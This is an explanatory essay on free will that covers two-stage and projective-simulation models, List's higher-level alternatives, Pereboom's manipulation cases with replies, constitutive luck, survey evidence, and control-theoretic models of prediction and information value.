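Dennett placed chance earlier in deliberation, before the reasoning that leads to a choice. In a 1978 essay, *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, he imagined a brain that generates considerations by a partly undetermined process. Suppose a woman has two job offers. Various points occur to her, such as the salary, the library, and a friend who lives near one of the jobs. She dismisses some as irrelevant and reasons from the rest, and this reasoning can be fully deterministic.

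The neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg gave a much simpler example in a 2009 essay for *Nature*. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It swims for longer between tumbles when its receptors detect that conditions are improving, so it still ends up where the food is.

Libertarians still disagree about where the chance belongs. "Deliberative" theories put it early, as Dennett's essay does, and "centred" theories put it at the decision itself. Potter and colleagues think both camps are mistaken, because asking where the random event goes assumes that the rest of the process is deterministic. They call that picture "determinism-plus-randomness" and prefer "pervasive indefiniteness", in which the brain's future is always slightly open. This is a little hard to reconcile with the two-stage account, in which noise is supposed to act only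 at the start.

### A cat that may or may not jump

Thomas Müller, a philosopher, and Hans Briegel, a physicist, have developed a model in which chance plays a part throughout. They aim to account for what they call free agency, which is more modest than free will and which cats and crows have but thermostats lack. A free agent makes a difference to what happens and has more than one possible response to each situation. It also varies its behaviour to get round obstacles, learns from experience, and acts in ways that make sense given its own needs or considerations. A lottery machine is not a free agent because it learns nothing and has no needs, even though its behaviour is not rigid.

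Their model, projective simulation, comes from research on artificial learning agents. The agent's memory is a network of "clips", each a remembered perception or action, or a short sequence of these. A perception activates one clip, and the activation hops at random from clip to clip until it reaches an action. If the action is rewarded, the hops that led to it become more likely.

In their example a cat sits on the floor by a sunny desk where her owner is typing. She begins by remembering how warm the desk is, and at each memory there are two equally likely ways to go on:

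| What the cat is remembering | One half | One half |
|---|---|---|
| The warmth of the desk | She jumps up | She remembers her owner's attention |
| Her owner's attention when she disturbed him | She jumps up | She remembers the brush-off |
| Her owner brushing her off the desk | She walks away | She returns to the warmth |

She jumps from the first memory with probability 1/2 and from the next with probability 1/4. With probability 1/8 she gets back to the warmth of the desk, and everything starts again. So if J is the probability that she jumps in the end,

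J = 1/2 + 1/4 + J/8

and J is 6/7. She walks away one time in seven. Now suppose she has had bad experiences on the desk, so that she jumps from either of the pleasant memories only one time in ten, and walks away from the unpleasant one nine times in ten. J then falls to about 0.21. Each decision is still a matter of chance, but the odds now reflect what has happened to her.

### The luck objection

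James used an imaginary replay to defend chance, and van Inwagen later used one to attack it. He imagined a woman, Alice, who has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and who tells the truth. Suppose the world returns to a moment before her choice a hundred times, and that she tells the truth in some of the replays and lies in others. Alice is exactly the same at the start of every replay. So nothing about her accounts for the difference, and her actual honesty looks like one draw in a lottery. (Luck in the character one starts out with is a separate worry, and it arises under determinism too.)

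Müller and Briegel apply the argument to their cat example and reject it. If the cat walks away, they argue, it is because she remembered the brush-off, and her history explains why she has that memory and how easily it comes to mind, whereas a coin toss with the same odds would explain nothing. They add that the replay story leaves out the intermediate steps. While the cat is thinking of the warm desk, her alternative to jumping is to go on thinking, and she can walk away only after recalling something that makes sense of doing so.

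Müller and Briegel are right that an undetermined act can have an explanation. But the objection concerns why the cat jumped *rather than* kept thinking. They grant that no complete answer exists, since both were possible given everything up to then, and they deny that anyone needs one to say that the cat acted. That seems fair for cats, but they take no position on whether moral praise, of the kind people might give Alice, needs more.

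Defenders of a two-stage model can add that chance affects only what occurs to Alice, and her own reasons decide what she does about it, so she will not act on a random impulse to lie if she cares enough about honesty. This removes the worst kind of luck, in which a stray event in the brain makes somebody act against everything she values, but some luck remains. Suppose the woman with two job offers has a 30% chance of thinking of her friend, and will take the second job if she does and the first if she doesn't. Her reasoning is flawless either way, but her 30% chance of taking the second job comes entirely from the generator.

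Verschure argues that if noise produces the options, the luck objection arises again within the mechanism, and the agent's behaviour varies without her being its source. He also asks why brains, which have robust ways of controlling noise, would allow this special kind. He directs these remarks at Dennett, but he also compares Mitchell's use of neural noise with a libertarian tradition that, in his words, "stalls in luck", and complains that Mitchell does not specify the principles of control.

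A plausible answer to the puzzle about noise is that a brain can suppress it while an arm reaches for a cup and tolerate it when no good plan is available. Random variation can be useful, as *E. coli* shows. Nobody chooses which thoughts will occur to her on any theory of authorship, including Verschure's, in which the options come deterministically from the agent's learning history. The options are presumably hers because her history shaped the process that generates them and because she can reject what comes up. A noisy process can satisfy both conditions, as the cat's changing odds illustrate, so noise is compatible with authorship but does not provide it.

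Mitchell has a harder problem. In his account, meanings, goals and selection for reasons give an agent control, and these would work as well with pseudo-random numbers as with real chance, which serves only to keep the future open. But if Alice's reasons fully determine her choice once she has her options, she cannot do otherwise at that point, and if they do not, her choice is partly luck. Potter and colleagues could reply that her reasons help settle what was open and do not compete with a random event. The replay is still a problem for this reply, because if Alice starts each run with the same reasons and the outcomes differ, her reasons did not settle the outcome.

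### Two futures from one state

List avoids any bet on physics. He thinks it unclear whether a final theory would keep the indeterminism of quantum mechanics, and he wants free will to survive either way. List takes his three conditions to be jointly necessary and sufficient for it:

- **Intentional agency:** she acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that she could take.
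- **Causal control:** her intentional states are the causes that make the difference to what she does.

Determinism most directly threatens the requirement that an agent have alternative possibilities. Compatibilists have often read "she could have done otherwise" as "if she had tried to, she would have succeeded". List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, considers this reading too weak, because it would count someone as able to do otherwise even if an obsession stopped him from trying. General abilities are not enough either, because a pianist who normally plays a sonata perfectly may freeze at an audition and be unable to play it. List requires alternatives that are possible for the agent in her actual circumstances.

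Suppose Ana is at a café counter, undecided between tea and coffee. Let X be her state as a psychologist might describe it, including her beliefs, her desires and her visible surroundings. Many arrangements of particles amount to X. Two of them, a and b, differ by a few molecules in her brain. The laws are deterministic, so a always leads to c, and b always leads to d. In c she is ordering tea (psychological state Y), and in d she is ordering coffee (psychological state Z).

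```
particles:    a ---> c        b ---> d

agent:             .---> Y  (tea)
              X ---|
                   '---> Z  (coffee)
```

Each microstate of the particles has exactly one successor. But different microstates can put Ana in the same higher-level state, X, and some of them lead to Y while others lead to Z.

List's definitions make this precise. A history assigns a state to each moment, and a set of possible histories is deterministic if any two that agree up to some moment also agree at every later moment. The histories of the particles are (a, c) and (b, d). They never agree, so the set is deterministic. Replacing each microstate with its psychological state gives (X, Y) and (X, Z), which agree at first and then differ, so this set is not deterministic. Determinism at the physical level therefore does not imply determinism at the psychological level. The mathematics is correct,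 so an incompatibilist cannot infer "only one action is possible for Ana" from "only one future is physically possible" alone. The incompatibilist needs a further premise linking the two, which List denies.

An agent will not always have an alternative. Ana would have none if every arrangement of particles that amounted to X led to tea. List accepts that new science could force him to give up his view. The view is close to Taylor and Dennett's broad reading of "could", but he finds their choice of worlds somewhat ad hoc. He uses a definite rule, which counts the histories that match the actual one up to now when described at the level of agents.

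### Is the fork only missing information?

Ana's brain is either in a or in b, and if it is in a, she will have tea. Description X leaves out which state it is in. So perhaps "both futures are open" means only that someone who knew only X could not tell which was coming. In that sense, the result of a coin toss is still open when the coin has already landed under a cup. Jerry Coyne makes this complaint about the weather, which he considers deterministic however random it looks, in *More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019).

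In Scientific American's *Free Will Is Real*, List grants that some people would call this openness merely "epistemic", but says that he takes it to be real. List (2019), in *The naturalistic case for free will part 3*, argues that some of our best explanations of human behaviour need agents who choose between alternatives. He takes this as a reason to believe that the openness is real, just as physicists believe in fields because their best explanations need them. In The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he compares levels of description to windows and denies that the view from the physical one is more real than the others. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) puts the idea in mathematical form and shows that a higher-level system can have symmetries that the physical system lacks. This may help explain why some psychological regularities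 are real patterns rather than illusions due to ignorance. *The Generative Programs Framework* (2023) offers support from physics, finding that it is no less correct to hold only the agent's state fixed than to hold the past microstate fixed.

These replies show that the coin is not quite a fair comparison. It is an objective fact about X that it can lead to either drink, and even someone who knew the position of every particle would agree that X sometimes leads to tea and sometimes to coffee. It is less clear that this is a fact about what *Ana* can do, because she is only ever in X by being in a or in b.

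List thinks a and b are irrelevant to what Ana can do. But his own framework connects the levels, since a leads to c, and anyone in c is ordering tea. So if Ana is in a, the physical facts guarantee that she orders tea. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to, and argues that physical determinism then rules out doing otherwise at the level of agency as well. *Compatibilist libertarianism* reaches a similar conclusion with an invented example, the "atomic slit case", in which physical information is relevant to what is possible for the agent.

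Suppose we add to the café example a scanner in the next room that can tell a from b and prints the result. If the printout counts as part of Ana's surroundings, her state is now either "X with a printout of a" or "X with a printout of b", and each of these states allows only one future. The scanner has removed one of her options without touching her. List could exclude the printout from her state because she does not know about it, but he cannot exclude everything she does not know about, since a locked door limits what she can do even if she has not noticed it. He could say that good theories of human action mention locked doors and not printouts of brain states. That may be true, but it would make Ana's options depend partly on what psychologists find useful to include in their theories.

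*No easy compatibilism* counts List among several authors who take a newer approach than denying that the past or the laws are fixed. But List still has to let the past vary, as Taylor and Dennett did for Austin's putt, though only in details too fine to appear in a psychological description. Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List's kind of possibility remains hypothetical, despite List's efforts to distance himself from that view. This seems right. List has a more principled version of the broad reading, but he has not found the power Graham asked for.

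### Do intentions cause anything?

Even if Ana has alternatives, she lacks free will on List's account unless her intentions make a difference to what she does. The causal exclusion argument is meant to show that they never do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Why Free Will Is Real*, a review of List's book, bases it on two principles. Applied to Ana, it goes like this:

1. Her movement towards the tea has a sufficient physical cause. (This is the causal closure of the physical world.)
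2. An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause, leaving aside odd cases such as two bullets that arrive together. (This is the exclusion principle.)
3. Her intention is not identical with the physical cause, because other brain states could have amounted to the same intention.
4. So her intention did not cause the movement.

List replies that this relies on the wrong idea of a cause. On the account that he and the philosopher Peter Menzies published in 2009, a cause is something that makes a difference, and it has to pass two tests:

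- If Ana intended to order tea, she would order tea.
- If Ana did not intend to order tea, she would not order tea.

Both tests are about situations much like the actual one. Suppose her intention consists in a particular pattern of firing, N1, and that slightly different patterns, N2 and N3, would have amounted to the same intention. The intention passes both tests. N1 fails the test about absence, because without it she would probably have had N2 or N3 and still ordered tea. So the intention made the difference, not the exact pattern. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave a similar example, in which a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. It pecks because the thing is red, since it would have pecked at crimson too.

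N1 is still sufficient for the movement, so List can accept the closure of the physical world. He rejects the exclusion principle, at least for causes that make a difference. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the strategy as leaving causation among the microstates in place and moving freedom to another level. Anyone who thinks that causing something means producing it will object that N1 still did all the producing, but this is a weak objection to a claim about control. People who want to change Ana's order need to change her intention, because swapping N1 for N2 would not change it. The same defence works for Mitchell's claim about meaning, because the rabbit's flight depends on whether the pattern stands for a hawk and not on which molecules carried it.

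The defence depends on how brains work. If small changes in firing often changed what people did while their intentions stayed the same, intentions would fail the first test. If intentions pass, Ana's path must fork before she forms her intention, because afterwards she will almost certainly have the tea. Before that point, nothing in her psychology settles which intention she will form, since that depends on whether she is in a or b. Her choice therefore looks like chance at the level where List locates her freedom, so he faces the luck objection too.

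This hardly matters for a choice between tea and coffee, but it matters more for Luther, who on List's reading *could* have recanted, though only by betraying his values. That is possible in List's sense only if some arrangement of particles consistent with everything Luther believed and valued leads to his recanting, so a difference in a few molecules would have been enough to make him betray those values. List and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 2014 that a free act needs the agent's endorsement as well as alternatives. Luther endorsed his stand and would not have endorsed a recantation. That is a good reason to call the stand his own, but it would be an equally good reason if he could not have recanted.

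## Thought experiments and surveys about blame

Suppose natural selection has given people all the abilities that Dennett, Mitchell and List describe, including the ability to foresee harms, weigh reasons and act on intentions. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that anybody deserves blame, because nobody chose the genes and childhood that gave them their self-control. Dennett thought this argument confuses being caused with being controlled.

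### Causes and controllers

Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, a lecture at Amherst College, uses remote control and ballistic flight to illustrate how a thing can have outside causes without having an outside controller. Someone who flies a drone by remote control sees where it is and corrects its course when the wind pushes it. Firing a cannonball causes its flight, but the person who fired it can do nothing about the wind once the ball has left the barrel.

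If determinism is true, the remote past caused everything a person does. But the past has no goal for her and cannot detect when she strays from one, so it does not control her in the sense defined at the start. Dennett concludes that autonomy, the ability to control oneself, does not depend on whether determinism is true.

Dennett also calls this ability vulnerable, because other agents can take it over. The writer Sam Harris has said that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that anyone who loves his strings will protect them from people who want to pull them, which requires keeping his thinking private. A poker player whose opponents can read her plans will soon do what suits them. Dennett thinks many people inflate this sensible wish for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which free will does not require.

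This answers anyone who fears that determinism turns people into puppets, but sceptics usually have a different complaint. According to *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a summary of the philosopher's 2014 book, sceptics trace both our actions and our characters back to "factors beyond our control". Those factors need not control us, just as I can lack control over the weather without the weather controlling me. The sceptic's argument requires only that people did not control what made them who they are.

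Pereboom also rejects only one kind of responsibility, the "basic desert" kind, in which a wrongdoer deserves blame just because she did the act and understood that it was wrong. Blaming a thief to deter other thieves does not require basic desert, because the blame is justified by its effects. Pereboom defines free will as the control that basic desert requires, so he and Dennett could agree on every fact about human self-control and still disagree about free will.

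### Professor Plum

Pereboom's main argument against compatibilism is meant to show that it does not matter whether a person's causes include a controller. He describes four deterministic cases in which a Professor Plum decides to kill someone called White. In all four, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. He responds to reasons, he approves of the desires he acts on, and he is able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons and to develop his character over time. Only the origin of his egoism changes:

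1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White. He would not have done so without the button.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically, and they intended the result.
3. Plum grew up in an egoistic community, whose training gave him the same tendencies.
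4. Plum has the same tendencies and comes to the same decision in an ordinary deterministic world, where nobody manipulated him.

Pereboom expects readers to find Plum blameless in the first case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility, so Plum must be blameless in the fourth case too. He thinks the best explanation for why Plum is blameless in all four is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If determinism is true, such factors determine everyone's decisions.

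Cohen recounts in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism* that Pereboom's 2001 version of the first case was more extreme. The neuroscientists produced Plum's mental states from moment to moment, and critics doubted that he was an agent at all. In the 2014 version, the neuroscientists influence him only briefly. People remain agents when something briefly makes them more selfish, so Plum presumably remains one in this version too.

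The argument does not rely on Plum being unable to do otherwise. Pereboom thinks that people can deserve blame without a relevant alternative, and he supports this with another case. Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if he first paid close attention to the moral reasons, but a neuroscientist has secretly implanted a device that would make him cheat if he paid that much attention. He never does, and he cheats without the device intervening. Pereboom leaves Joe's decision undetermined, because otherwise an incompatibilist would not agree that he is to blame. Joe could have paid more attention, but he had no idea that the device would then have made him cheat and so excused him. Pereboom still judges him blameworthy.

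If that is right, blame depends on where an act comes from. Taylor and Dennett, with their broad reading of "could", and List, with the forks in Ana's psychology, tried to show that people have alternatives under determinism. Even if they fully succeeded, that would not refute Pereboom's argument.

### Finding a difference between the cases

In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr divide the replies into two kinds. Those who give "soft-line" replies accept that the manipulated person is blameless and look for a difference between him and an ordinary person. Those who give "hard-line" replies hold that he is to blame.

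Dennett's distinction suggests a soft-line reply, since the neuroscientists have goals for Plum but nobody does in the fourth case. But an accident can change a person in the same way a manipulator could. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, one of the kindest people alive, who sleeps through a strange electromagnetic storm and wakes with a murderer's values. She thinks it over, decides to kill her neighbour, and does. Nobody controlled Natalie, so anyone who finds her blameless needs a different explanation.

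Perhaps Natalie and Plum are both excused because the change bypassed their ability to think about their own values. Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that what happens under direct manipulation is not an exercise of the victim's agency at all. That may be right about the button case, but it is less helpful when the manipulators finished their work before the victim became an adult.

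The philosopher Alfred Mele invented an extreme case of this. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws and the complete state of her deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote in a woman named Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She does not intervene again, and Ernie grows up, learns and deliberates like anyone else.

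Diana's case also complicates the contrast between a drone and a cannonball. A gunner loses control of the ball because she cannot foresee every gust, whereas Diana can foresee every disturbance and so never needs to correct anything. If she had wanted a different event, she would have made a different zygote. This looks like control, although it works ballistically. If another man's zygote arose in the usual way and he lived the same life as Ernie, thought for thought, it would be hard to believe that he deserved blame while Ernie deserved none. Having a controller matters a great deal, partly because Diana ought to share the blame, but it does not obviously reduce Ernie's blame.

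Verschure rejects Pereboom's cases. He calls the manipulated Plum a paradox, because Plum is supposed to meet historical conditions on control while outsiders set his values. He also thinks the third case depends on the behaviourist idea that training stamps behaviour onto a passive organism. Learning research since the psychologist Edward Tolman has shown that learners help select what they learn, based on their own state and history. Verschure therefore sees the agent's contribution as the difference that Pereboom denies.

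Verschure is right about learning, but Pereboom can accept the correction. Suppose young Plum was an active learner who took up his neighbours' selfish maxims and ignored the generous ones. He did so because of what he was already like, and if determinism is true, something earlier made him like that. Verschure's other complaint is hard to reconcile with his own theory. He concedes that an indoctrinated or manipulated agent could have the capacity he calls normative self-governance, and he treats how the agent acquired its norms as a separate question, which he calls "provenance". If so, an agent could have working self-control and values that came from outside, and we still need to know whether to blame it.

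### Holding Plum responsible

The evolutionary account fits a hard-line reply more naturally. If free will is a capacity to foresee, weigh reasons and control oneself, Plum has as much of it in the first case as in the fourth. Cohen points out that Plum's reasoning and decision are intrinsically the same in both cases, down to the neural details, and differ only in what caused them.

Cohen uses this to challenge compatibilists who think that free will requires an ability to do otherwise. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin. When the cellist Jacqueline du Pré is on an aeroplane without a cello, she keeps her "narrow" ability to play, because she still has the skill, but she lacks the "wide" ability, which also requires an opportunity. Narrow abilities depend on what a person is like inside, so Plum has the same ones in the first and fourth cases. The button could at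 most have deprived him of an opportunity. But if a button that guarantees his decision removes his opportunity to decide otherwise, it is hard to see why a past that guarantees the same decision does not remove it too.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt readily took the hard line, holding that the origin of the conditions that led to a choice does not affect how free it is. Most people find this difficult to accept about Plum, and defenders have tried to make it easier. John Martin Fischer suggests that readers notice Plum's lack of autonomy and mistake it for a lack of responsibility. Others suspect that readers blame Plum less because they are outraged at the neuroscientists, although that cannot explain away the sympathy people feel for Natalie.

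Michael McKenna's cleverer reply is to read the four cases backwards. An open-minded person who starts with the ordinary Plum has no decisive reason to think him blameless unless she already accepts incompatibilism, so she should suspend judgement. Pereboom himself says that neighbouring cases do not differ in any relevant way, so she should also suspend judgement about the Plum with the button. McKenna adds that real people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report, and we do not usually stop holding them responsible.

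The argument for "no relevant difference" supports Pereboom and McKenna equally well, so the result depends on which verdict one trusts more. Someone sure that the first Plum is innocent can follow Pereboom, and someone sure that ordinary wrongdoers are often guilty can follow McKenna.

A manipulated agent can seem blameless even when her choice is undetermined. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's about Paru, a kind woman who dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators give her a killer's values overnight. The past and the laws of nature leave three outcomes open: she chooses to kill Peter, she chooses to kill Pecker, or she faints. She kills Peter. Most people who excuse Natalie, whose action was determined, will presumably excuse Paru too, although her future was open in the sense that libertarians want. So Mitchell, who relies on an open future, also has to explain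 why manipulation undermines responsibility. This gives compatibilists only limited help, because it is difficult to build a convincing version of Ernie's case in which his actions are undetermined.

### Mele and Dennett on a person's history

Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that an agent's history matters to autonomy and responsibility. Dennett attacked this view in *Freedom Evolves*. A later pair of Mele's cases shows what they disagree about.

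Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings, so he freely set out to get rid of the misgivings and succeeded. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sweet Sally went to bed last night with a character that made her incapable of violence. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. On reflection, she sees that the desire fits her values perfectly, and that afternoon she kills him.

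Many people will blame Chuck and excuse Sally, although they have similar values and abilities to respond to reasons when they kill. If those verdicts are right, blame depends on something besides what agents can do when they act.

Dennett's conception of free will makes this hard to accept. In *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt, he defines free will as "the moral competence of an autonomous agent". A person who has a competence now has it regardless of how she acquired it. A driving examiner, for example, tests whether a candidate can drive, regardless of who taught her.

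Some philosophers take positions in between. McKenna has suggested that someone like Sally is as responsible for the killing as someone like Chuck, but responsible for fewer things, because Chuck is also to blame for having become a person who kills. Others think manipulation reduces blame without removing it. Montminy and Tinney, whom De Marco and Cyr cite, say this about the Plum with the button. He refrains from murder in only a small proportion of the nearby possible worlds where he could gain by it, so doing the right thing is harder for him than for most people. Their argument uses the same kind of nearby worlds that Taylor and Dennett used for Austin's putt, and it lets blame vary by degree, as one would expect from the evolutionary account.

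McKenna's suggestion explains why Chuck seems worse without denying that Sally has a working capacity for control. But it raises the same problem about an earlier choice. On this view, Chuck deserves extra blame because he chose to silence his misgivings, yet he was a boy who already enjoyed torturing animals when he made that choice, and he had not chosen to be that way.

### Luck in one's character

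Gregg Caruso and the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky apply this thought to everyone. Suppose two men each find a wallet and are tempted to keep it. One restrains himself and the other gives in. The first has more self-control, but he got it from genes and parents he did not choose. If he built it up by practice, he needed some patience to practise, and he did not choose that either. So the sceptics conclude that the first man deserves no credit and the second no blame. Philosophers call luck in the traits a person has constitutive luck. Unlike luck through chance, it remains even if nothing is random.

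Dennett and Caruso debated the point in *Just Deserts* (2021). In a passage quoted in the Philosophics blog post *Moral Responsibility* (2022), Dennett answers that Caruso's claim about factors beyond our control is true only of people who could not become autonomous agents while growing up. He says some people cannot control themselves because of mental disabilities, but normal people can manage "under all but the most extreme circumstances". He considers this difference morally important, and obvious to anyone who separates control from causation.

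The difference is real, and any sensible legal system needs it. But Dennett means control over what one does as an adult, while Caruso means control over how one became that kind of adult. A woman can control her temper very well without having had any control over whether she would become someone who could learn to.

Dennett could use his argument about mammals again and say that responsibility for oneself builds up gradually. A six-year-old has almost no say in her own character, but a sixteen-year-old has some. This does not remove the luck, because some children start with more patience and find it easier to acquire the rest.

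His other reply is that responsibility is a social status. CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018), a talk announcement, describes moral responsibility as a status that cultural evolution produced and that people maintain, as they maintain ownership and money. Money is real even though it would be worthless if nobody accepted it. McElvery's *Dennett on Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports another lecture, in which Dennett spoke of a "Moral Agent Club". Adults who can control themselves are members. They can sign contracts and run their own lives, and in return they have to answer for what they do.

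It makes sense to blame people and not stones because people can foresee blame and adjust their behaviour. Verschure's definition of responsibility similarly treats credit and blame for past acts as feedback that shapes later choices. But the usefulness of blame does not establish basic desert. Pereboom also accepts a forward-looking kind of responsibility, and he thinks a society of sceptics could still deal with crime.

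The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, as Caruso suspected when he opened the exchange, but they still disagree about whether a wrongdoer deserves to be worse off even if nothing good would come of it. The evolution of self-control explains how people became able to keep rules. That ability is a reason to hold them to rules, but an account of how it arose cannot show that people who fail to use it deserve to suffer.

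Dennett came to wonder whether the term "free will" was worth keeping. In a passage in Why Evolution Is True's *Is Dennett rethinking free will?* (2014), he says the everyday concept has two nearly inconsistent criteria: free will is supposed to be morally important, and a determined choice is supposed not to be free. He had always given priority to the first. Then he met scientists who cheerfully denied having free will and thought this had no bearing on morality. They advised him to ask instead whether science threatens "moral competence", and he began to see the benefits. Jerry Coyne, who wrote the post, agrees about dropping the term but thinks we must hold people responsible for their acts without holding them *morally* responsible.

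List keeps the term "free will" and does not require control over what shaped one's character. He describes free will as something people often consider a precondition for moral responsibility, but a precondition need not be enough. Someone could meet List's three conditions for free will and still deserve no blame, for instance because she had no way of knowing that the medicine she handed over was poisoned. On this view, someone can doubt basic desert without doubting free will.

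### Surveys of philosophers and the public

Much of this debate depends on predictions about what people will find intuitive, such as the prediction that many readers will excuse Sally, and a survey can test them.

Almost 60% of professional philosophers are compatibilists, according to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023. Compatibilism is therefore a mainstream position, but the survey does not show that most philosophers would blame Plum, because compatibilists disagree about manipulation, and some think free will does not require alternatives. Majority support also does not make the view true, although specialists who have weighed the arguments are worth listening to.

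Members of the public are a better source on what "free will" ordinarily means. Verschure cites research that found people in different cultures converging on three components of free will: being able to choose, acting in line with one's desires, and not being coerced. None of these involves the laws of physics, which is encouraging for compatibilists. List cites Carstensen and colleagues (2025) for the idea that people ordinarily think of a free choice as a fork in the road, where the agent could go either way. List uses this against critics who say that compatibilists water down free will. It is the right sort of evidence, since these critics are claiming that compatibilists depart from ordinary usage.

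Someone may believe that she could have ordered coffee without having any opinion on whether the same arrangement of particles could have led to it. Her belief therefore doesn't show whether she has in mind List's fork, which exists at the level of psychology, or one that physics leaves open as well. Asking her directly is also difficult, because if a questionnaire says that the past and the laws determine all her choices, she may take this to mean that her deliberation makes no difference. In that case she is rejecting fatalism, and her answer is little evidence of what she thinks about determinism.

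McKenna points out another weakness of intuitions about strange cases. Our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices, so we should expect them to be indecisive in very different settings. An experimenter could measure part of the setting's effect by giving Sally's story to one group and Natalie's to another. If readers blamed Natalie more, part of their sympathy for Sally would be a reaction to the psychologists. That would help explain the intuition, but deciding whether Sally deserves blame would still require an argument.

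According to List, a 2024 study by Astobiza suggests that the public broadly believes AI systems lack free will. This is evidence about how people apply the concept, and perhaps about how they picture computers, but not about what any computer can do. To find out whether a particular defendant could restrain himself, a court likewise has to examine him rather than poll the public on the meaning of "free".

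## Mathematical models of what prediction and control are worth

A lizard that dodges a falling stone predicts and steers better than the stone does. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists have tried to calculate how much better, and how much an organism could give up for such an improvement and still benefit. Their models bear on the claims that prediction and control come in degrees and that natural selection could have favoured more of them, but not on whether physics leaves the future open.

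### Correcting errors and preventing them

Control engineers distinguish two ways of keeping a variable at a preferred value. In feedback, a system measures an error after it occurs and acts to reduce it. In feedforward, a system detects or expects a disturbance and acts before it causes an error.

Suppose an open door cools a greenhouse by 1 °C a minute. The heater can replace exactly the heat the door lets out, but it needs three minutes to warm up. A thermostat switches it on once the temperature has fallen by 1 °C, so by the time the heater works, the greenhouse is 4 °C too cold. A gardener who expects to open the door for a delivery at noon can switch the heater on at 11:57, so the temperature never falls.

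But if the delivery is late, she overheats her plants. Feedforward works only as well as the prediction it relies on, while feedback also corrects for disturbances that nobody foresaw. However, feedback responds only after an error has occurred, so a lizard that waited for a stone to hit it before moving would move too late.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Control also depends on how many responses a system has. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

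Here is a case with four disturbances and two responses, where the letters w to z stand for outcomes:

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | x |
| 2 | x | w |
| 3 | y | z |
| 4 | z | y |

If w is the preferred outcome, the system can produce it under disturbances 1 and 2, but not under 3 or 4. Its most uniform result is w, w, y, y, which it gets by responding A, B, A, B. No table with four disturbances and two responses would allow fewer than two outcomes, because the system must use some response at least twice, and by assumption that response gives a different outcome each time. Producing w under all four disturbances would take at least four responses.

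The system also has to tell the disturbances apart. A sensor that separates disturbances 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 is enough to limit the outcomes to two. One that separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 also supplies one bit of information, but all four outcomes still occur. So information helps control only if it bears on which response to choose.

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) cites Ashby's law as a basic formulation of the idea that information guides adaptive behaviour. The law's main assumption is that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. This assumption often fails, so an animal in a varied world doesn't always need many responses. For example, a tortoise that withdraws into its shell gets much the same outcome whichever predator is biting it.

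### What a cue is worth to a lineage

Ashby's law counts outcomes but doesn't measure how much they matter. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann measure information by its effect on reproduction. They define its fitness value as the greatest loss of fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for the ability to obtain it. They later developed the idea with the biologist Matina Donaldson-Matasci.

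*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces the mathematics to John Kelly, who worked out how a gambler should use inside information. Biologists noticed that his result resembled "bet-hedging", Dan Cohen's explanation of why some seeds of annual plants do not germinate. If some seeds stay dormant, the lineage survives a year that kills all the seedlings.

A hypothetical desert plant lives for one year. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each year's weather is independent of the last. Every seedling has to commit to a wet-year or dry-year form before the weather arrives. It leaves three offspring if its form matches the year and none otherwise.

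If all the seedlings take the wet-year form, they leave 1.5 offspring each on average, but the first dry year ends the lineage. Suppose instead that a fraction x take the wet-year form. The population then multiplies by 3x in a wet year and by 3(1 − x) in a dry one. Growth over many years depends on the product of these factors, and therefore on the average of their logarithms:

½ log₂(3x) + ½ log₂(3(1 − x))

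This is greatest when x is one half. The population then multiplies by 1.5 every year, which is a growth rate of log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.585 bits a generation. (A rate of one bit means that the population doubles.)

Now suppose that the seedlings can detect a cue, such as the temperature in spring, which forecasts the weather correctly in 90% of years. The best strategy is for nine in ten to take the form that the cue indicates and for one in ten to take the other. The population multiplies by 2.7 when the cue is right and by 0.3 when it is wrong, so its growth rate is

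0.9 log₂ 2.7 + 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = 1.116 bits a generation.

Over ten typical years, one seedling would have about 58 descendants without the cue and about 2,300 with it. If every seedling followed the cue, they would leave more offspring in an average year, but they would all die the first time it was wrong.

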